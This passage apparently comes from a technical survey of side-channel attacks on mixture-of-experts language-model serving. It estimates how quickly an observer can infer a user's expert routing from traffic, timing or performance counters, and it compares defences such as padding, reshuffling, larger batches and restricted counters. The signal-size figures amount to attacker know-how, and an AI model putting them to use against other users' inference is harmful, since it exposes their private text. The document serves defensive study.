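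A rough calculation suggests that the observer would not need long. An average expert receives about 284 tokens in a full decode pass. If one expert is 10% more popular than another and tokens are routed independently, the difference between their counts reaches three standard deviations after six or seven passes. Real tokens are not independent, so the observer would need longer, but probably much less than the minutes between reshuffles. Reshuffling after every pass would prevent this, but the copying would take up much of the running time.

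Two features of real systems change this estimate in opposite directions. Copying popular experts onto several GPUs evens out the load, which makes the experts harder to tell apart by popularity. But in the early layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed function of each token selects its experts, so anyone who knows the function could calculate each expert's popularity from ordinary word frequencies. Reshuffling also does nothing against an observer who times the exchange, because the busiest GPU receives the same amount of data whichever GPU it is.

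### Larger batches and restricted counters

Larger batches hide a user's text among more text from other people, but the protection grows slowly. If a batch becomes four times larger, the random variation in the load only doubles, so one user's contribution stands out half as much. In the earlier calculation for an observer who already suspects a text, each pass of about 9,100 tokens gave a signal of 1.3 standard deviations, and 100 passes gave about 13. To reduce the signal from all 100 passes to 1.3, the batch would have to be 100 times larger, which in decode would mean about 910,000 requests at once. Requests sent by the attacker add no protection, because the attacker can work out their load and subtract it.

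Restricting performance counters and profiling tools has little downside except that it makes programs harder to tune. It stops an attacker in another virtual machine who depends on the NVLink counters, and one who depends on a profiler to count the GPU's threads. It does not stop timing attacks such as Song and colleagues' attack, which needs only the GPU's ordinary clock. Nuriyev and Kulp say operators should also protect logs of expert choices as carefully as the text itself, which would keep attackers from getting the router telemetry that helped with membership inference.

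### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Observer it could stop | What it hides | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full padding | Anyone who sees message sizes | Which experts the text used | Up to 4 times the traffic in the four-GPU example, 32 for DeepSeek-V3 | Works by design; traffic measured on one DNA model |
| Padding to the busiest expert | Anyone who sees message sizes | All but one number per layer | 1.38 times the data on a DNA model | Tested with 16 genomes |
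| Constant footprint | Co-tenant timing host memory | Footprint, but not duration | Not measured | Tested with artificial transfers |
| Separate memory controllers | Co-tenant timing host memory | Nearly all of the victim's activity | Not measured | Tested with artificial transfers |
| Random routing | Anyone who infers expert choices | The choices in random layers | 1.0 to 1.6 points of accuracy for one layer | Only the loss of accuracy measured |
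| Reshuffling experts | Anyone who identifies experts by location | Which GPU holds which expert, briefly | Copying weights | Untested |
| Larger batches | Anyone who sees only total loads | One user's share of the load | Longer waits | Untested |
| Restricted counters | Co-tenant reading counters | Exact byte and thread counts | Harder to tune programs | Does not affect timing attacks |

An operator can protect against co-tenants without most of this overhead by renting out whole servers, so that no stranger's program runs beside the model. Large expert-parallel services mostly do this already. Defence against co-tenants matters more for smaller models that share a server with other customers, but the two measures Song and colleagues tested address only the host-memory channel, not NVLink or the network card.

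A customer who does not trust the operator has fewer options. The operator decides where each virtual machine runs and can watch the links from outside, so the customer cannot rely on separate memory controllers or restricted counters. The customer controls the software inside the virtual machine, so they can still use padding and random routing and choose how to split the model. Of these options, an all-gather or tensor parallelism best protects the words of a text.
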